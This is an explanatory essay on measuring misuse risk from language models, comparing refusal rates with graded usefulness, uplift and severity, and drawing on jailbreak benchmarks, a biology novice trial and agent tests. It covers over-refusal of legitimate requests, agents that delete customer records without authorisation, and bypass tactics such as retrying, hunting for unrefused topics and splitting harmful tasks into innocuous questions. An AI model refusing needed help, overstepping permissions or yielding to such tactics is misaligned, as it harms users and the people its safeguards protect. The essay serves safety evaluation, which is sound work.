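The developer of a general-purpose chatbot usually doesn't know who will read its answers or what decisions depend on them, whereas a hospital that uses a language model to write notes knows both. A question about a toxic plant could come from a gardener, a crime writer, a worried parent or a poisoner, and all four might word it the same way.

A simple test is to send the model requests it should decline and count how many it answers. If it answers 1% of them, an analyst building a fault tree for deliberate misuse might enter 1% as the probability that the model helps a wrongdoer.

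The refusal rate is a poor fit for a harm event in a fault tree, because many answers are useless to a wrongdoer and some refusals do harm by denying help to someone who needs it. Mistakes can also prevent harm. A wrong dose in a clinical note can injure a patient, but a wrong instruction may stop a poisoner. A new version of a model that makes fewer mistakes can therefore be more dangerous at the same refusal rate.

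Suppose a developer sends 10,000 harmful requests to each of two models.

| Invented figures | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests answered | 100 | 500 |
| Compliance rate | 1% | 5% |
| Answers useful to a wrongdoer | 50 | 10 |
| Useful answers as a share of requests | 0.5% | 0.1% |

Model A is five times as safe as model B when we measure compliance, but one-fifth as safe when we count useful harmful answers.

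### Scoring how useful an answer is

Researchers who study jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to answer requests its safeguards should block, have run into this problem. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) points out that many papers claimed success rates near 100%, and that many evaluations counted any response without an explicit refusal as a success. One paper reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4, but when Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce the result, most of the answers were vacuous or incoherent.

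Their benchmark, StrongREJECT, has 313 prohibited requests and an automatic grader. The grader is a language model that decides whether the response is a refusal (0 or 1) and rates how specific and how convincing it is, on scales that run from 0 to 1 after conversion:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A refusal scores 0, and so does a rambling answer with nothing specific or convincing in it.

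Souly and colleagues compared this grader and several others with human judgement. They had five people rate 1,361 responses from four models and treated the median rating as correct. The table includes HarmBench, a classifier from another team.

| Method of grading, on a scale from 0 to 1 | Average overstatement | Average error, all responses | Average error, responses people rated above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
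| Searching for refusal phrases and counting the rest | 0.484 | 0.580 | 0.372 |
| HarmBench | 0.013 | 0.090 | 0.239 |
| StrongREJECT | 0.012 | 0.077 | 0.196 |

Counting non-refusals overstated the harm by almost half the scale. It also tended to rank the 17 jailbreak methods in the opposite order from humans (rank correlation −0.39), although with so few methods a correlation of that size could be due to chance.

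StrongREJECT did much better, but its error was more than twice as large for responses that people considered at least somewhat harmful. Refusals and nonsense are easy to score, so they lower its average error. A fault tree for misuse depends on the harmful responses, where the grader is least accurate.

A high score also doesn't mean an answer is correct. The grader rates how convincing a response is, and the version of the instructions reprinted in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) tells it to choose the higher score when in doubt. Souly and colleagues chose requests that anyone with internet access could answer well within an hour. That made the benchmark safe to publish, but even an answer with a perfect score might save a wrongdoer only an hour's work.

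Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured correctness directly. They made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as school mathematics, then got round the refusals and marked the answers. The "tax" is the share of the model's ordinary accuracy that is lost in the process:

jailbreak tax = (ordinary accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / ordinary accuracy

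Accuracy after the jailbreak covers only the questions the model answered. Across eight methods, the tax ranged from almost nothing to 92%, and it varied widely even between methods that got past refusals equally often.

Suppose a model normally gets 95% of the questions right, and two methods each have a compliance rate of 99%, meaning they obtain an answer 99% of the time. The method with no tax produces about 94 correct answers per 100 questions, while the method with a tax of 92% produces about 8.

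Reducing the compliance rate by the average tax could understate the risk, because a wrongdoer has no reason to use an average method. The best methods in the study had little or no tax, so the reduction could disappear for anyone who found one. The tax also compares a model only with itself, so a model that can't do chemistry can have a tax of zero and still be no use to someone making a poison.

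### Refusals that withhold help

A model that declined every request would have a perfect refusal rate on harmful ones. Developers call the refusal of legitimate requests over-refusal, and it needs its own branch in a fault tree:

harm from refusals = (frequency of legitimate requests for needed help) × (probability of refusal) × (probability that the refusal leads to harm)

Suppose a parent asks how many tablets are dangerous for a toddler. A refusal rate counts a bare refusal the same as one that tells the parent to call a poisons line, though the first could delay treatment and the second may do no harm.

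Harmless requests are also far more common than harmful ones. If a model receives a million harmless requests and 1,000 harmful ones, and refuses 1% of the harmless ones and 99% of the harmful ones, it refuses 10,990 requests. About 91% of these come from people who meant no harm. The harm branch may still be small, because most of these people can look elsewhere, but its size can't be estimated from the refusal rate on harmful requests.

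*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI changed its training to handle requests whose intended use is unknown. OpenAI had trained earlier models either to answer in full or to refuse, depending on the user's apparent intent. One of them, o3, fully answered a technical question about igniting a material used in fireworks, but refused a more suspiciously worded request for the same information. A refusal rate therefore depends partly on how testers phrase their requests.

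The new method rewards each response according to a simple product:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both factors range from 0 to 1. A detailed answer that seriously breaks the safety policy has a safety of 0, so its reward is 0 however helpful it is. A refusal with an explanation and a good alternative might have a helpfulness of 0.5 and a safety of 1, for a reward of 0.5. Training thus favours partial answers that leave out the dangerous details, and a count of refusals and compliances has no category for these. *ALTSTEER* (2026) instead keeps the refusal but adds an explanation and constructive alternatives, which would not change the refusal rate.

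Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. A language model graded each response as safe or unsafe and rated the helpfulness of the safe ones from 1 to 4, with 1 for a bare refusal. It rated the harm of the unsafe ones as negligible, low, moderate or high.

A separate test used 620 prompts related to biological risk, some of which only looked dangerous. Of the unsafe answers from o3, 42.7% were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% for the reasoning version of GPT-5, which had the new training. These are shares of unsafe answers, so an analyst has to multiply them by each model's rate of unsafe answers to get its overall rate of moderately or highly harmful ones. GPT-5 also gave fewer unsafe answers than o3, but if it had given 2.9 times as many, the two models would have produced the same number of moderately or highly harmful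 answers.

In a more controlled comparison, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. On malicious requests about illegal activity, the version with the new training gave unsafe answers slightly more often, but Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were probably less severe. A developer who looked only at the rate would have concluded that the new training was worse for those requests.

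All the authors worked for OpenAI, and a model graded the responses. To check the results, they had outside reviewers judge responses to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity without seeing OpenAI's policy. The reviewers rated 85% of o3's responses and 90% of GPT-5's as safe. Unsafe ratings were therefore a third less common for GPT-5 than for o3. The worst rating was half as common.

The severity grades are still unsuitable as basic events. A "high" grade can mean that the worst outcome is severe or that a moderate one is very likely, so the grade already includes some estimate of probability. Multiplying the rate of "high" answers by a probability of harm would partly count that probability twice, as can happen with severity ratings for clinical notes.

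### Weighting by uplift

A correct and detailed answer adds nothing to the danger if the person could easily have found it elsewhere. Uplift is the difference that the model makes, and a simple version of the harm-rate identity for misuse is:

extra harm per year = (attempts per year) × (probability that the model gives useful help) × (added chance of success with that help) × (damage per success)

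Including uplift can reverse a ranking again. Suppose each of model A's 50 useful answers repeats what is in any library and raises someone's chance of success by 0.01 percentage points, while each of model B's 10 useful answers is hard to find elsewhere and raises it by 1 percentage point. If each answer goes to a different person, model A adds 50 × 0.0001 = 0.005 expected successes and model B adds 10 × 0.01 = 0.1, which is 20 times as many.

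The result depends on what the wrongdoer would otherwise have used. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) compares a capable, safeguarded model with a weaker one that answers everything, so the capable model provides uplift only on tasks that the weaker one can't do. With this baseline, the uplift from a company's model can fall because a competitor releases an unsafeguarded one, even though the total danger has increased.

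Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work out a fuller model for a hypothetical developer. It covers novices with less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm, and it treats safeguards as something that costs them time:

1. Experts estimate how many attempts novices make each year, how long they are willing to spend, and how their chance of success grows with time if they have no AI model.
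2. The developer uses capability tests to estimate the same curve for novices with an unsafeguarded model.
3. A red team, made up of people paid to get round the safeguards, records how long it takes to get a set of harmful requests answered.
4. The developer adds this time to the curve from step 2 to get the curve for the safeguarded model.

The risk for each curve is then:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

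Here a is the number of attempts per year, D is the expected damage per success, p(t) is the chance of success after time t, and f(t) is the distribution of the time people spend. The uplift is R with the safeguarded model minus R with no model. (The paper's formula for the second term contains the curve for the unsafeguarded model, apparently a misprint.)

Suppose novices make 100 attempts a year, of which 90 last four weeks and 10 last 40 weeks. Suppose also that getting around the safeguards makes the work take four times as long, so a novice gets as much done in four weeks with the safeguarded model as in one week with the unsafeguarded one.

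| Invented figures | No model | Unsafeguarded model | Safeguarded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success after 4 weeks | 0 | 1% | 0 |
| Chance of success after 40 weeks | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| Expected successes per year | 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Uplift, in successes per year | | 1.3 | 0.1 |

The safeguards remove more than 90% of the uplift, mostly because the 90 people with little patience give up before they make progress. The refusal rate doesn't appear in the calculation. A model that refuses 99% of harmful requests delays a wrongdoer very little if each new try takes ten seconds, but much more if repeated tries lead to a ban. Clymer and colleagues estimate the time lost to a ban separately and add it to the red team's time.

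The delay can also disappear suddenly if someone publishes a jailbreak that works on every request. In one simulation, the risk passed a hypothetical developer's limit three months after such a jailbreak appeared. The developer commits to fixing such problems within one month and keeps its red team working throughout the deployment. A basic event with one fixed probability could not represent this change.

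Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and accept that some of its assumptions are false, although they argue that a developer can make all of them conservative. One assumption is that the number of attempts stays fixed, but a helpful model might encourage people who would never otherwise have tried.

### The randomized biology trial

The added chance of success is hard to estimate because nobody can run experiments with real wrongdoers. The largest public substitute is a trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to have access to language models and the internet, and 76 to have access to the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked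 alone on tasks that resemble steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%). The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

The uplift formula uses the difference between the rates, which is −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about −10 to +7 points by a standard method for small counts. An analyst who entered −1.4 would conclude that the models prevent harm. Entering zero because the difference was not significant would be no better justified. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would succeed. At the low success rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

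Other results suggest that the models helped a little. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of participants with models succeeded, against 55.3% of those without. Participants with models were also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to language models multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The absolute gain depends on the starting chance. A ratio of 1.42 would raise a 6.6% chance by 2.8 points, but a 0.01% chance by only about 0.004 points.

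Tests on computers had suggested much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them. A METR post (2026) by one of the trial's co-authors notes that o3 had outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. People do not get the full benefit of such a model. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, novices with models scored 28% on a virology test on which experts averaged 22%, while the latest models scored 55% to 61% on their own. The newest of these may be better than the ones the novices used, which could explain part of the gap.

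One explanation for the trial's result is that laboratory work depends on practical skill that text can't convey. Another is that the models' advice was wrong. Joe Torres, a co-author of the trial, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". A grader that rates answers by how convincing they are would give these high marks.

Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks to see how much of the failure came from bad advice. In the DNA assembly task, 60 people with models requested materials and 12 succeeded. Many requested several DNA fragments and used the wrong ones. The trial's records had hidden this because they counted 56 of the 60 as having requested the right fragments, which suggested that most of them then failed at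 the bench. In their final attempts, 27 of the 60 used the wrong fragments and another four the wrong method, so only 29 could have succeeded. The 12 who did are 41% of those 29, about twice the success rate among all 60.

The people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work, so correct advice would not necessarily have raised everyone to 41%. Still, the models' mistakes seem to explain part of the low uplift. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, and suggest that a new trial could find more uplift. A developer that replaced a 2025 model with a 2026 one would need a new estimate of the added chance of success, even if both models refused the same requests.

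The trial's setting also limits its use as an input. The models had no safety classifiers enabled, so the trial measured something close to the uplift from unsafeguarded models. The participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory, which a lone wrongdoer would first have to set up, but they had to stop after eight weeks and could not seek expert help. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

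### Retries, chosen targets and combined answers

A wrongdoer may look for harmful requests that a language model fails to refuse, and can try as often as the developer allows, whereas a pedestrian doesn't look for the spot where a car's detector is weakest before stepping into the road.

If a model answers a harmful request with a probability of 1% on each independent try, the probability of at least one answer in 100 tries is:

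1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Independence therefore makes failures to refuse more dangerous, whereas it made missed camera frames less dangerous. A tracker can bridge isolated misses, so persistent misses cause most of the danger. A person who needs an answer only once benefits from isolated failures to refuse, because repeating a refused request may eventually get an answer. If the model always answered the same 1% of requests and always refused the rest, repeating a request would achieve nothing.

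But the person could look for a request among the 1% that the model answers. Suppose a test covers 100 harmful topics, and the model refuses everything on 99 of them and answers everything on the last. The refusal rate is 99%, yet anyone interested in the last topic gets an answer every time. If people seek out situations where the model makes errors, the frequency of a situation in the harm-rate identity depends on the probability of an error in it. A test set that matched last year's requests would not represent next year's if the weakness became widely known.

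*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* considers attackers who get help with a harmful task by combining answers to innocuous-looking questions. Each answer might correctly receive a harm score of zero, so a rate per answer would not capture the harm. The basic event's probability should be per attempt, where an attempt can include hundreds of requests over several weeks and more than one model.

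To weight such attempts, an analyst would like to simulate what people do with the answers, but there is no single equivalent of the car's planner, because a gardener, a crime writer and a poisoner do different things with the same text. The identity could have a branch for each kind of user, although the developer would have to guess how common each kind is. Testing each kind is also slow. The biology trial took eight weeks for one kind of user and one kind of project, and its result for novices can't simply be applied to trained biologists. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that experts can use agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, to test far more designs than before.

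### Agents that act directly

An agent can carry out steps itself instead of giving a person advice to follow. GovAI reports that agents can increasingly do some biological design work themselves. In the trial, novices had trouble using advice to choose the right materials. An agent that chose the materials itself would remove part of that barrier, yet its refusal rate might not change.

Agents that manage files, send emails or run code can cause harm even when their user means no harm. Developers can count the test runs in which an agent does something unauthorised, but this count is as crude as a compliance rate.

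| Invented results from 100 runs each | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with an unauthorised action | 10 | 2 |
| Action | Saves a temporary file in the wrong folder | Deletes customer records |
| Reversible | Always | Only if there is a backup |

Agent A has five times as many bad runs as agent B, but few companies would prefer agent B. Counting runs also gives a run with one unauthorised action the same weight as a run with nine.

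The weight for an agent's action depends mostly on the system around it. Suppose agent B does 1,000 tasks a day and tries to delete customer records in 2% of them, or 20 times a day. If its permissions block 95% of these attempts, one deletion a day gets through. If backups restore the records nine times out of ten, the company permanently loses some records about once every ten days:

1,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.1 losses per day

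If an administrator then gives the agent full access to the database, the rate rises to two losses a day. The agent hasn't changed.

This calculation is easier than the one for text in one way. The company knows which permissions the agent has, so it can run the agent on a copy of its systems and see what happens, much like a closed-loop test of a car. The simulation is less reliable when an action affects people outside the company, such as sending an email that nobody can take back.

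An agent's refusal isn't always safe. An agent that declines a task before starting usually leaves everything as it was, but one that stops halfway through moving records between two databases may leave both incomplete. Similarly, a car that stops for no reason on a motorway creates a hazard.

### Comparable rates and contestable weights

Developers still have good reasons to measure refusal and compliance. Two companies can run the same requests and compare the results, and an outsider can repeat the test without knowing anything about wrongdoers. The measurement is also cheap. Even with the more elaborate StrongREJECT grader, Souly and colleagues could test a dozen jailbreak methods in about 15 minutes for less than a dollar. If the compliance rate on a fixed set of requests jumps from 1% to 5% after an update, the developer should investigate without waiting for an estimate of the uplift.

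A raw refusal rate still contains weights, even though it avoids explicit guesses about use. It weights every request on the list equally, so whoever writes the list decides how much each kind of harm counts. A list with 50 requests for insults and one for a nerve agent gives the insults 50 times as much weight as the nerve agent request.

Weighted rates reflect harm more closely than raw rates, but the estimates behind them vary greatly. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the biology trial's result. Thirty were superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, and the rest were experts in biosecurity or virology. The median forecast was that 27% of the participants with models would complete the core tasks, but 5.2% did. The virologists were furthest off, with a median of 40%.

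The same forecasters estimated the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or cause $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. The range narrowed considerably after the forecasters saw the trial's result and one another's estimates.

The forecasters also did not expect risk to grow in proportion to uplift. If a future trial found that models made novices five times as likely to succeed, the forecasters' median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. This makes sense because the definition of an outbreak includes laboratory accidents, and people other than novices could cause one deliberately. Multiplying the whole outbreak risk by five would give 1.5%, more than twice that estimate.

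This uncertainty lets a developer choose convenient numbers. Suppose there are 10 attempts a year and the model gives useful help in 20% of them. The same biology trial could be cited to support three values for the added chance of success. The developer could use zero, because the trial found no significant difference. A more cautious analyst could use 2.8 percentage points, from the combined estimate of 1.42, and a pessimist could use 7 points, the upper end of the interval for the difference. The expected number of additional successes per year would be 0, 0.056 or 0.14.

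Always choosing the most pessimistic value also has drawbacks. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly conservative evaluations could "cry wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily. A company burdened this way might also make its model refuse more, which would deny people with legitimate questions help they need.

A developer could make the weights harder to manipulate by having people outside the company set them before the test. It could also publish the raw counts, sorted by the usefulness and severity of the answers, beside the weighted result. Anyone who disagreed with its estimate of 0.056 successes a year could then replace the uplift figure and redo the multiplication.
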